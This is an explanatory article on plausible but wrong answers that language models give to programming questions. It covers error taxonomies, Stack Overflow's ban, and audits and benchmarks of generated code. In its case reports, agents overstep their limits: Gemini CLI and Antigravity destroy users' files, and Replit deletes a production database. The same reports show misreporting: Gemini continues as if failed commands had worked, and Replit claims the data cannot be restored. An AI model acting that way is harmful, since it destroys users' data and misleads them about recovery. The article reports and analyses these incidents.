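# Plausible but wrong answers from language models to programming questions

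## What counts as a wrong programming answer

Large language models are AI systems that produce text in reply to text. Programmers use them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or through assistants inside their code editors, to get a few lines of code, an explanation of a fault or a command to type. Many of the replies work, but others look right and are wrong. They include an option that the tool lacks, name a piece of software that nobody has published, or misdescribe what a function does. A wrong answer often has the same neat layout and even tone as a correct one, which makes it hard to catch for a reader who asked because they didn't know the answer.

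### Commands, packages and versions

Programmers control many tools by typing commands into a terminal, a window that accepts lines of text and prints text back. Take this one:

`pip install --upgrade requests`

The first word, `pip`, is the program, the usual package installer for the programming language Python. The subcommand `install` selects one of pip's several jobs. `--upgrade` is a flag, an option that changes what the command does. It makes pip fetch the newest release even if an older one is already on the machine. `requests` is the argument, the thing the command acts on.

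A command can be wrong even when its program, subcommand and flag all exist, because flags belong to particular subcommands. For example, `pip list --upgrade` fails with an unknown option error. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a command checker that treats the flags of `git commit` separately from those of `git`, a program that records the history of a project's files.

The argument above, `requests`, is a package, which is reusable code that a programmer installs by name. Packages come from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, where anyone can publish under an unused name. A program uses a package through its API (application programming interface), the set of functions, parameters and addresses that a library or online service offers. A version is a numbered release of software. Developers may add, rename or drop functions and flags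 between versions, so an answer that was right for last year's version may be wrong for this year's.

### Errors and hallucinations

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) divides wrong code into ordinary errors and hallucinations. An ordinary error is a bug in code whose tools, functions and methods all exist, while a hallucination relies on something that does not exist or cannot be true. The error is ordinary if a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what it refers to, and a hallucination otherwise.

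Quicksort is a standard method for putting a list in order. It picks one item, moves smaller items to one side and larger ones to the other, then repeats the process on each side. Suppose a model writes quicksort but puts the boundary between the two sides one place off. This is an ordinary error, because moving the boundary fixes the code and the result is still quicksort. If the code also imported `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist, the import would be a hallucination, because debugging could not correct it and it would have to be removed.

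The definition also covers false claims about methods. Dasu and colleagues give the example of code that supposedly carries out "Jordan-Perron breakthrough factoring", a fictional way of splitting numbers into their factors in polynomial time, meaning fast enough to stay practical as the numbers grow. Even if every line were valid Python, the description would be false, and fixing the code could not make it true.

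The test classifies errors by the kind of repair they need, which has little to do with how much harm they cause. An invented flag is a hallucination even though replacing it with a real one may take seconds. A misplaced boundary in a payroll program could cost a great deal of money and still be an ordinary error.

Some cases are hard to classify, mostly those where a model picks a real function that is wrong for the purpose. Dasu and colleagues call this an error if the function could meet some reading of the request, and a hallucination if the answer credits the function with behaviour it doesn't have. One model in their tests recommended `pip install pywfm` for reading the files that an oscilloscope saves. The pywfm package exists, but it dates from 2015 and relates to a statistical technique called factorization machines. Finding the name in the registry would have reassured the reader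 without showing whether the package could read oscilloscope files.

Researchers draw this line in different places. Dasu and colleagues point out that earlier classifications started from wrong code on solvable tasks, where a bug and a fabrication both appear as a failed test. "Hallucination rates" from different papers may therefore measure different things.

They got around this by giving models unsatisfiable requests, which are programming requests that have no correct solution because they name something that doesn't exist or ask for something impossible. The right reply is to point out the problem. A model that writes the code anyway may produce a confident fabrication, which is a hallucination delivered as complete code with no warning. It may also hedge, warning that a package might not exist and then using it anyway. Or it may solve a different problem without saying so, which is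 task substitution. Task substitution can also make answers to solvable requests wrong. For example, a user may ask for the stretch of a list with the largest sum, counting only stretches of even length, and the model may give the textbook solution for stretches of any length.

### Loud and silent failures

How soon someone notices the error also matters. A loud failure produces an error message when someone installs, compiles (translates into a form the machine can execute) or runs the code. For example, a tool will normally stop and print an error message if a command contains a flag that the installed version doesn't support. A silent failure produces no error message, and the code or command seems to have worked. Althoubi gives the example of an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file whose lines have since shifted by one. The edit overwrites the wrong lines, and the damage shows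 up much later, if at all.

Hallucinations and ordinary errors can each cause a visible failure or go unnoticed. The faulty quicksort might run off the end of the list and crash, or it might return a list with two items out of order and no error message. The `torchtext` import fails at once, but the factoring code may run well, since only its description is false. Dasu and colleagues found that 47% of hallucinations failed before the code could run, while 43% left the code able to run, with a false claim as the only sign of a problem.

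Programmers can detect silent failures by writing tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. But a test only helps if it runs the part of the code that is wrong, and the person who writes it has to know the correct result.

An answer that causes a visible error can also start to fail without one, even if the answer itself doesn't change. When a language model invents a package name that nobody has published, the install command fails and the user learns that something is wrong. But models often invent the same names repeatedly, so an attacker can register one of them and publish harmful code under it, a practice called slopsquatting. The same command then succeeds and installs the attacker's code.

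### Stack Overflow's ban

The problem became public within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions, volunteers answer them, and users vote to sort good answers from bad. On 5 December its moderators banned answers written with ChatGPT. They called the ban temporary because the moderators available that weekend did not think they had the right to impose a permanent one.

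Stack Overflow's *Temporary policy* (2022) states that ChatGPT's answers were too rarely correct, and that the bad ones "typically look like they might be good". Many of the people posting them lacked the expertise or willingness to check them first. People posted thousands of these answers, and spotting a bad one often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject, so the volunteers could not keep up.

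Users described the same imbalance in the discussion below the announcement on Stack Overflow. One estimated that an answer took seconds to generate and minutes to check. Another said that poor human answers are fairly easy to recognise because they tend to be badly written or lack explanations, whereas the faults in generated answers became apparent only when somebody tried to use them. The same person had seen members post more than 50 answers in under a day after writing few in years. The site soon increased the wait between answers for its newest members from three minutes to 30.

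These claims come from people who had read a great many of the posts, but the moderators gave no error rate. Researchers later checked ChatGPT's answers to the site's questions by hand and counted the mistakes.

The ban was still in force on 29 July 2026 and was no longer called temporary. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) covered every generative AI tool and ruled out using one even to reword an answer written by a person. The stated reason has hardly changed since 2022, except that the subject expertise needed to spot a bad answer has gone from "at least some" to "significant". Perhaps the answers had become harder to catch, or perhaps only the wording was edited. Either way, the claim about how often the tools are right goes back to the chatbots of December 2022, so it is poor evidence about the models of 2026.

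Enforcement has been less consistent than the policy's wording. According to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a notice on the discussion board of the sister site Server Fault, the company at one point told moderators across its sites not to act on a post merely because it seemed to be AI-written.

### From chatbots to agents

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents to the site's annual developer survey used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a company executive as saying that 64% of respondents to the 2026 survey visit the site less often for simple questions, though developers also report going there to verify what an AI has told them.

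The way people use the tools has also changed. In 2022 a person typed a question into a chatbot, copied the answer and ran it. If an error message came up, the person read it and either asked the chatbot again or looked for help elsewhere. By late 2026 an agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files itself, often runs the code and deals with errors instead. It runs a command, reads the output and, if that is an error message, tries something else.

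Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the previous year's annual survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. The two surveys had different respondents, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling alone. But in the April survey, 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let them run wholly on their own.

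An agent that tries a nonexistent flag will usually get an error message and can correct the command before its user notices anything. A silent failure produces no message, and Althoubi argues that the mistake then carries over into whatever the agent does next. The mistakes that still reach users are therefore probably silent more and more often, but this is an inference from how agents work, and confirming it would take records of real agent sessions. Users who once looked at each command before running it may also now see only the finished result.

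In June 2026 Stack Overflow (2026) opened a trial version of a separate exchange for agents. Agents can search it for solutions that others have tried and draft their own posts, which they are instructed to show to a human before publishing. The company justifies the service by arguing that plausible answers have become easy to generate but not to check. It has a product to sell, but its moderators made much the same complaint in December 2022.

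### What each kind of evidence can establish

A case report can prove that a particular mistake happened and what harm it did, but not how common such mistakes are. To measure that, experts read a sample of answers and mark the errors, which gives a rate for those questions and that model at that date. Automated tests cover far more answers and allow a fair comparison between models, but the rates depend heavily on the prompts. In tests by Dasu and colleagues, rephrasing a request as routine work was associated with a hallucination rate 21 percentage points higher, so they present their figures as rates for their own benchmark. A test made up of unsatisfiable requests also can't show how often developers make such requests. Theory can explain why a model trained in a certain way would guess instead of answering "I don't know", if the assumptions hold for real models. Only experiments with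 people show directly whether readers notice a wrong answer, and a participant with a set task and a time limit may be more or less careful than a tired employee. Surveys cover habits and complaints across a whole profession, but they rely on respondents' memories. The 2026 edition of the developer survey by Stack Overflow (2026) drew 30,903 responses, but the respondents chose to take part and heard of it mainly through the company's own channels, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns. The survey's question about AI use also changed that year, which makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable. Workplace records don't depend on memory, since they log what developers changed and later undid, but they seldom show whether a wrong answer from a model was the cause.

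## Documented cases and what they cost

### A service that cannot exist

OpenCage sells a geocoding API, which turns place names into map coordinates and coordinates into addresses. In January 2023 some of its new users began to answer "ChatGPT" when the company asked how they had heard of it. OpenCage's *Our story begins. “Hey, ChatGPT is cool”* describes how these sign-ups went from occasional to steady over about eight weeks. But unlike other trial users, many of these newcomers sent a handful of requests and then stopped. When the company asked why, a few replied that it didn't work.

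Most of them wanted to locate a mobile phone from its number. ChatGPT had recommended OpenCage for this and supplied Python code to copy and paste. According to The Decoder, the prompt "reverse phone number lookup script" produced an explanation and a script that tried to connect to OpenCage's servers. OpenCage has never located phones and can't, because a number doesn't reveal where the phone is. An app on the phone has to read its coordinates, with the user's permission, before OpenCage can convert them into an address.

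The answer looked right because most of its parts were real. The company exists, its API accepts requests from Python programs, and it works with location data. Before ChatGPT's release, OpenCage (2022) had complained about YouTube tutorials that made the same promise, and explained how their script worked. The script used a library to look up the country code at the front of the phone number, so +91 became "India". It then sent the word "India" to OpenCage, which returned the coordinates of the centre of the country to seven decimal places (22.3511148, 78.6677428). If ChatGPT's code worked the same way, it gave a wrong location without reporting an error, and only someone who already had an idea of where the phone was could have noticed.

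OpenCage blamed the video tutorials for ChatGPT's answer. This is plausible, since both made the same unusual mistake about the same company, but OpenCage couldn't inspect the training data to confirm it. The company said ChatGPT did more damage than the videos because people have learned to be sceptical of advice from other people but not yet of advice from an AI, and because ChatGPT operates on a much larger scale. Scale alone might explain the difference. OpenCage described the problem as "several orders of magnitude" bigger than the handful of sign-ups the videos had caused, but it published no counts. In 2022 it had written of "more and more" support requests because of the videos, so the comparison is probably imprecise.

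The users lost some time. OpenCage, which had no part in the exchanges, received daily support requests about a product it didn't sell. It wrote its post partly to have somewhere to send these people.

### Features that vendors added afterwards

Unlike OpenCage, Soundslice could build the feature that ChatGPT had wrongly attributed to it. Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into playable, editable notation. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Adrian Holovaty (2025), one of its developers, describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the logs of failed scans. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music in plain typed characters, usually with a line of dashes for each string and numbers for the frets.

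The scanner couldn't read this notation, and Soundslice had never advertised that it could, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*. Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and it told him to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it. A musician would have had little reason to doubt this, since Soundslice does play uploaded music and many guitarists use tablature.

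Soundslice considered putting up notices telling visitors to ignore ChatGPT. Instead it built an importer for ASCII tablature and changed the text in its scanning tool to point people to it. Holovaty had ranked this near the bottom of the software he expected to write in 2025. He was glad to add something useful but felt the company had been forced into it, and he asked whether developers should add features in response to misinformation. He didn't say how much work the importer took or how many of the misdirected visitors stayed, so it's hard to say whether Soundslice lost or gained by it.

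The people ChatGPT misled about Soundslice were mostly musicians, but the same thing happened with code at Instant, which makes a database for app developers. Niki explains in *Gaslight-driven development* that Instant had one function, `tx.update`, to both add and change records. Language models kept writing `tx.create`, which didn't exist, and Instant eventually added it.

Niki offers two arguments for changing an API to match what models invent. A model has been trained on a vast number of other APIs, so the name it invents is likely to be the one a newcomer would try first. Its mistakes also reveal problems that vendors would otherwise miss, because developers who misuse an API tend to blame themselves, read the documentation and fix their code without telling the vendor. The drawback is that models pull every product towards the most common design, which doesn't help vendors whose products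 work differently for a good reason. Niki suspects that few products do.

A vendor can add a missing function but can't make a phone number reveal a location, so this kind of adaptation has limits. Adaptation also makes hallucinations harder to measure. An answer containing `tx.create` was a hallucination until Instant released the function and has been correct since, even if the model hasn't changed. A test that uses an old list of functions would still count it as an error. An attacker who registers a package name that a model invented also makes the name real, but puts harmful code behind it.

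### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works from the command line. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which reproduces part of a Mashable report, quotes him calling himself a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding" (making software by describing it to an AI). He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

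WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) goes through what followed. The agent pointed out, correctly, that it couldn't rename the folder it was running in. It proposed to create a new folder and move the files there, which was a sensible plan. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, and then this:

`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

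The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder, and the two dots stand for the folder one level up. The agent continued as though both commands had worked, but Gupta found no new folder on his desktop. He asked the agent to undo the changes, and after several searches it reported that it had lost his data. The loss was limited to files from earlier experiments with Claude because Gupta had kept them in a separate test folder. Google didn't respond to Mashable's request for comment.

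The fate of the files is less certain than the news reports suggest. The `move` command can rename a file as well as move it. For example, `move notes.txt archive` puts the file inside `archive` if a folder of that name exists, but renames the file to `archive` if nothing has that name. Gupta concluded that Windows had renamed his files one by one to the name of the missing folder, each overwriting the one before, until only the last was left. He cited Microsoft's documentation, but warned that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool worked and had written the analysis with the help of AI. The warning survives in a Hacker News discussion of his post, which the site frontpage copied.

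Microsoft's page on `move` doesn't describe this behaviour or mention missing target folders. It does state that the command prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of stored commands). PowerShell, a newer Windows terminal program, has a different command that can also be run as `move`. Microsoft's *Move-Item* describes what happens there when the folder is missing. The first file takes the folder's name, and then an error message appears because a file of that name already exists. By that account, Gupta should have lost track of one file and kept the rest.

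Several people in the discussion on frontpage made similar objections. One wrote that the older `move` command, given several files and a missing folder, stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another pointed out that overwriting would have left a single file with the folder's name on the desktop, and the output of Gupta's commands showed none. Some suspected the restriction that kept Gemini CLI inside its project folder, since the new folder would have been outside it, but nobody could show how this would make files vanish. One commenter claimed that Windows creates the missing folder in such a case, which would mean the files had arrived safely.

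Gemini CLI's own explanation was that `mkdir` had probably failed silently and the moves had sent the files to an unknown location. A commenter on *Another AI fail*, a post on the forum feddit.it, thought this made no sense either.

A man who didn't know the command asked an AI what had gone wrong, then published an explanation that doesn't match the documentation it cites. WinBuzzer repeated the explanation as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* also describes the moves as overwriting all but one file, though it labels the account as alleged. The explanation may itself be a plausible but wrong answer to a programming question, and it spread further than the objections to it. The database links to Gupta's bug report and a purported record of the whole session, which is more evidence than most such cases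 leave.

The agent never checked that the new folder existed before moving files into it, which was a mistake regardless of how the files disappeared. Listing the contents of the parent folder would have been enough.

### Antigravity and the lone backslash

Google launched another agent, Antigravity, in November 2025. Within weeks, a Greek photographer reported that it had wiped his D: drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him as Tassos M. He knew a little web programming and wanted a tool to sort photographs into folders by rating. According to the agent's own account, its command to clear the project's cache (temporary files that a program can recreate) targeted the top level of the drive instead. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, but Tassos had most of the files on another drive.

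A similar report appeared on Google's AI developer forum the following summer. The user who posted *CRITICAL BUG* was using Antigravity on a Windows 11 laptop to download scientific journals and process maps. On 21 July 2026 a download failed, and the user told the agent to stop, delete the working folders from that session and start again. The agent deleted files across the whole C: drive. According to a message from the agent that the user pasted into the thread, the command was `rmdir /s /q \`.

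`rmdir` removes a folder. The flag `/s` makes it also remove everything inside the folder, and `/q` (for quiet) turns off the confirmation prompt. The backslash specifies where the command acts. Windows uses backslashes to separate the names in a path, the address of a file or folder. `journals\2026` means the folder `2026` inside the folder `journals`, starting from the user's current folder, while `\journals\2026` starts from the root, the top level of the current drive. Microsoft's example for `move` uses the second kind of path, `\data\*.xls`, to refer to spreadsheets in the drive's `data` folder. A backslash alone therefore means the root itself, which contains every folder on the drive.

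The agent's message gave a "syntax error" as the cause, but the command is well formed. Both flags exist and do what they should, so checking them against a manual would have turned up nothing wrong. By the definitions of Dasu and colleagues, this was an ordinary error, because the right folder name would have fixed it. It is unclear from the message how the name went missing. To someone approving a long series of clean-up commands, this one would have looked much like those before it.

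All of this comes from one user, who quoted the agent's description of what it had done and whose own story later changed. In the first post, the user reported losing decades of files that could not be recovered and complained that the agent had run the command without asking for confirmation. In a later post, the user reported that most of the files had been synced to the cloud and were back. The user also acknowledged that the tool "frequently asks for execution permissions" and that, after months without problems, granting them had become a habit. The user still had to reinstall Windows and expected to lose days of work.

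Replies in the thread mostly blamed the user. One person wrote that Antigravity asks before it runs a command, so anyone who automates the approval can't blame the tool. Another argued that whoever gives an agent full access to a machine is responsible for the result. Tassos had faced the same criticism for switching on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without user input. He accepted part of the blame but thought Google shared it for building a system with no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. The user in 2026 argued instead that if people must inspect every line in case one erases the drive, the agent no longer saves them the work they bought it to do.

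I think the replies are right that approval prompts were available, but a prompt protects only people who can read the command.

Being asked to approve a lone backslash wouldn't help someone who doesn't know what it means, and someone who does may have stopped reading the requests after seeing many harmless ones.

### Asking an agent what went wrong

In both the Gemini CLI and Antigravity cases, much of the public story comes from the agent's description of its own mistake. People in the discussion on frontpage disagreed about how far to trust such descriptions. One argued that a model can't look back at why it did something, so it only produces what a person might say in its place. Another replied that it can at least reread the session record, which is often long and hidden from the user by some tools. Both points seem fair. An agent that quotes a command from its log may well quote it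 correctly, but its explanation of why it chose that command is closer to a guess.

Descriptions of the damage can be wrong too. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the production database (the live data) of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. The Register reports that the platform told him it couldn't restore the database, but he recovered it with a rollback, which returns data to an earlier state. If he had believed the answer, he might have given up on recoverable data.

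### Which mistakes become case reports

These cases show that a wrong answer can send customers to a company for something it can't do, and that a well-formed command can erase a drive. They are a poor guide to the typical harm. None includes a figure for financial loss, and in the two Antigravity cases the users recovered most of their files because they had copies elsewhere. The same command would have done far more harm to users without copies.

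OpenCage and Soundslice learned that some people who had received the false answer came to them, but never learned how many had received it. They found out partly by luck, because OpenCage asked new users where they had heard of it and Holovaty read Soundslice's error logs. A company that did neither might have seen only a few unexplained cancellations.

Most invented functions are never reported, because they cause an obvious error and are soon fixed. For the same reason, the programmer Simon Willison calls hallucinations the least harmful mistakes that models make in code. He worries more about mistakes that cause no error, but these are also scarce among case reports, since someone has to notice a mistake before reporting it.

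Public collections of incidents are also selective. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents gathers them from news sources, which are more likely to report a wiped drive than a wrong date format. The AI Incident Database groups an incident that closely resembles an earlier one under the first report. This keeps the collection readable, but it means that a mistake could become ten times as common without increasing the number of entries.

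## Audits of answers and the types of error they found

### ChatGPT on Stack Overflow's questions

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers without counting the mistakes in them. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) counted the mistakes in ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the site. They put each question to ChatGPT in a fresh session and checked the answers by hand. They used the free version, which ran on GPT-3.5, because most users had that one. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the error rate is out of date, but the types of error are still useful.

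About a third of the questions asked how to do something, a third asked why some code failed and a third asked about a concept. They were also split about evenly between the most viewed 10% of questions on the site, questions with average view counts and the least viewed 10%. Roughly half were posted after ChatGPT's release.

Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the human answers that Stack Overflow marked as accepted and consulting documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They often disagreed on the first 20 answers, where their Fleiss's kappa was 0.45 (1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce). They discussed the disagreements, merged overlapping labels and tried again until kappa reached 0.83. Then they split the remaining answers between them, so only one person judged most of the 517. The labelling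 took about 216 hours of work.

Of the ChatGPT answers, 52% contained something incorrect. One wrong sentence was enough to count, so some of these answers may still have been useful. The most common problem was a conceptual error (54%), where ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. For example, someone asked how to use public and private access in C++ and got a list of the benefits of hiding data. Factual errors (36%) were untrue statements, such as a claim that a function solves a problem it doesn't solve, or a link to a page that doesn't exist. Code errors (28%) were examples that failed to run or gave the wrong output, and terminology errors (12%) were misused terms, such as the heading "perl" above Python code. The percentages for each type must be shares of the incorrect answers, since 54% is more than the 52% of answers with any error, and they add up to more than 100% because many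 answers had several types.

Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% a wrong API, library or function, 11% incomplete code and 2% wrong syntax. Syntax errors, the rarest type, are also the easiest to catch, because the code won't run. The 39% isn't a hallucination rate, because it includes real functions that ChatGPT used wrongly as well as functions that don't exist.

ChatGPT's answers were fully correct for 55% of popular questions and 42% of the least viewed ones. It also did better on questions from before its release (53%) than on later ones (42%). Kabir and colleagues attribute both differences to training data. The popular questions averaged about 28,750 views and the unpopular ones 42, so the web probably has far more pages about the popular problems. For the older questions, the accepted answers may have been in the training data. People with unusual problems therefore get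 less reliable answers and probably have fewer other pages to check them against.

### Audits of generated code

Other researchers have checked only the code, without the explanation around it. In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six models write functions for 230 tasks from real Python projects, with ten attempts per task. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 3,120 pieces of code that five models wrote for tasks from real Python and Java projects and from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises.

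Both teams sorted mistakes by what the code conflicted with. Zhang and colleagues found that 43.5% of the mistakes conflicted with the request, 31.9% with general facts about programming and libraries, and 24.6% with the project the code was meant for. Liu and colleagues found that 39.6% conflicted with the request, 34.9% with general or project knowledge, and 25.5% with other parts of the same code, mostly because the model used a variable it had never defined. Failing to do what the user asked was the most common type of mistake in both audits, as it was in ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions.

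When the models made the project errors, they had a description of the function and its first line, but not the rest of the project. One model called `generate_default_schema()`, but the project's function was `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`. A programmer who couldn't open the project's files would have had to guess too. Liu and colleagues retried seven answers that had library or project errors, this time with relevant project code in the prompts, and two still had such errors. Agents can open the files, so these mistakes are probably less common in 2026 than these shares suggest.

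### How much depends on the auditors

Both teams call all these mistakes hallucinations, using the word much more broadly than Dasu and colleagues do. For Liu and colleagues, a hallucination is code that openly contradicts an established fact, including anything stated in the request, while a mistake in reasoning is an ordinary error. One of their tasks defines a sequence of numbers in which `tri(1)` is 3. By their definition, a program that starts with `tri(1)` as 1 contains a hallucination, while one that starts correctly but then reads a number it hasn't calculated yet contains an ordinary error. Dasu and colleagues would call both ordinary errors, since someone debugging either program could fix it without replacing anything nonexistent.

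The totals depend heavily on how hallucination is defined. Liu and colleagues found hallucinations in 36% of their samples, but 46% of the failed samples contained none. In *CoHalLo* (2025), annotators found hallucinations in 6,683 of 15,000 answers (45%) from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two studies used different models, problems and definitions, so the totals alone don't explain why the rate was higher in *CoHalLo*.

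Individual labels can be doubtful too. The XOR operation compares two binary digits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. One model wrote code that gave 0 for two ones and 1 for everything else, which is wrong for two zeros. Liu and colleagues labelled this a gap in the model's knowledge of computer theory, although they conceded that it could be an error of logic. Their explanation that the model took XOR to be 1 only when both digits are 1 is wrong, because the code they print gives 0 in that case.

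Another approach starts from developers' complaints. *What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025) covers 258 unhelpful ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared in discussions of software problems on GitHub. The fault was clear in 137 of them. ChatGPT's answer was incorrect in 54, incomplete in 39, outdated or irrelevant in 19, unclear in 14, and fabricated or nonsensical in only 11. The problems were real rather than test exercises, but the study couldn't count mistakes that the developers missed.

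### What newer models get wrong

Most of the models in these audits are old. The newest is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) from Liu and colleagues' study. It hallucinated least of their five models, but a larger share of its hallucinations concerned libraries and projects. The most common type of hallucination in the other four models was doing something other than what the user asked, which ranked third for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning may help a model follow a request more than it helps with facts the model never learned.

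Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by seven models in C, C++, Java and Rust. They had GPT-4.1-mini label the programs because there were too many to read. Its labels exactly matched human labels on 81% to 91% of the 600 programs that people also labelled, depending on the language and kind of failure. On the same C++ problems, the older Qwen2.5 14B produced 2,486 compilation errors, GPT-4.1-mini 347 and the newest model, gpt-oss-120b, 102. Gemini 2.0 Flash left out a necessary import 532 times, and gpt-oss-120b once.

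These are all loud failures, because Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran and gave wrong results. They also tested whether models could correct their mistakes after seeing the test results. The corrected program passed every test in only 12% to 15% of cases for most types of compilation error, and in 5% of cases for undeclared variables. A corrected program could also stop producing an error message but still fail the tests, so a loud failure can become a silent one.

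*RoadmapBench* (2026) covers stronger models working as agents on long software upgrades, and classifies 3,603 of their failures. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of its tasks. Only 4% of its failures were build errors, which stop the software from being assembled, while 38% were defects such as a wrong formula or condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 45%, and build errors made up 38% of its failures. GPT-5.4 most often left out part of the work. Most of the best model's remaining mistakes were therefore ones that a successful build wouldn't reveal. It had the fewest failures in total, so it didn't necessarily make more of these silent mistakes than weaker models.

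Newer models still invent functions when their training data includes little code in a language. *CangjieBench* (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a programming language with little public code available for training. The annotators developed their error categories from 788 failures by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Even when the models' code was valid Cangjie, it sometimes called methods that the language lacks. This fits the earlier finding that ChatGPT did worse on unpopular questions.

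Kabir and colleagues checked the sentences around the code, but none of these newer audits does. The closest evidence comes from *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a test of factual questions about programming and computing, on which GPT-4o averaged 50.7 and GPT-5 averaged 67.2. GPT-5's score is a clear improvement but still leaves plenty of room for false explanations. Short factual questions are also only a rough substitute for the explanations people get with their code.

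### Eight types of wrong answer

The table combines these schemes and separates some mistakes that they group together. The examples for misread questions, wrong logic, nonexistent parameters, other versions and missing project context come from the studies, with some code shortened. The other three examples are illustrations.

| Type | Example | How it shows itself | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
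| Misread question | `return "OK"` when the request specified `"SUCCESS"` | Usually silent; the code does something else properly | Comparing the result with the request |
| Wrong logic | XOR code that gives 1 for two zeros | Wrong results for some inputs, or a crash | A test on those inputs |
| Nonexistent function or parameter | `datetime.timedelta(year=1)` | An error message when that line runs | Running the line, or reading the documentation |
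| Real function credited with behaviour it lacks | `round(2.5)`, described as giving 3; Python gives 2 | Usually silent | The documentation, or a test of the claimed behaviour |
| Code for another software version | `sns.violinplot(..., bw=1.5)` for seaborn 0.13.0 | An error, a warning or nothing, depending on the change | The documentation for the installed version |
| Missing project context | `generate_default_schema()`, which the project lacks | Usually an error message when the line runs | Searching the project's files |
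| Working but insecure code | `"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"` | Works until someone types in a harmful "name" | A security review, or a test that attacks the code |
| False explanation | `time.sleep(5)`, described as a pause of 5 milliseconds; it lasts 5 seconds | The code does what the user wanted | Checking the sentence against the documentation |

Some answers fit more than one row. A mistake about a function can lead to faulty code, as with `round`, or appear only in the explanation, as with `time.sleep`. In the second case, the reader may have no trouble until they use the function in another program. Running the code once is a good way to find nonexistent names, provided the line containing the name runs, but it is unreliable for finding most other types of error.

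### Code for another version

Developers who want to replace a function often deprecate it first, which means that it still works but they advise against using it and may remove it in a later version. Code that uses the old function can therefore work on one computer and fail on another.

The seaborn example in the table comes from *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025). Seaborn is a Python library for drawing charts. GPT-4o mini was asked to use version 0.13.0 to draw a violin plot, which shows how a set of values is spread out, with the smoothing (bandwidth) set to 1.5. It used the parameter `bw`, which had been deprecated by that version in favor of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

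The benchmark contains 328 such problems from 26 Python libraries, and each prompt states the version to use. The leading models solved about half on the first attempt, with OpenAI's o1 highest at 51.2%. The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen code for the right version during training. They had trouble telling it apart from code for other versions. When Misra and colleagues gave models the error message from a failed test, many improved by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, went from 49% to 66%.

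Much of the outdated code in models' answers comes from their training data. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that the code models learn from was written for many versions of each library, and some of it mixes deprecated and current functions. A model can therefore go on recommending an old function after the library has changed. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of eight Python libraries in which 25% to 38% of the models' API uses were deprecated.

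Models often write code that doesn't run even when they are told about a library change. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes to Python libraries and described each one to 11 models, mostly small or older ones such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini. About 75% of the replies made some use of the new function or parameter, but only 43% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised that share to 66%. Asking the models to review their own code also helped, by about 11 points when combined with step-by-step reasoning.

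The best evidence on newer models comes from *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 29 versions of three scientific Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy). GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on functions that stayed the same across versions and 86.1 on functions that changed. Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. These problems are much smaller than the older benchmark suggests, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Extra reasoning raised scores, but models still did worse on changes in recent versions.

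Cipollone and colleagues also distinguished three kinds of wrong name: those the library never had, those from a different version, and those that exist in the right version but belong to another function. When models had to choose a function, they almost never picked one from the wrong version. Their mistakes were mostly either invented functions or real ones that didn't fit the task. But when they had to list a function's parameters from memory, generally 6% to 14% of the parameters came from another version.

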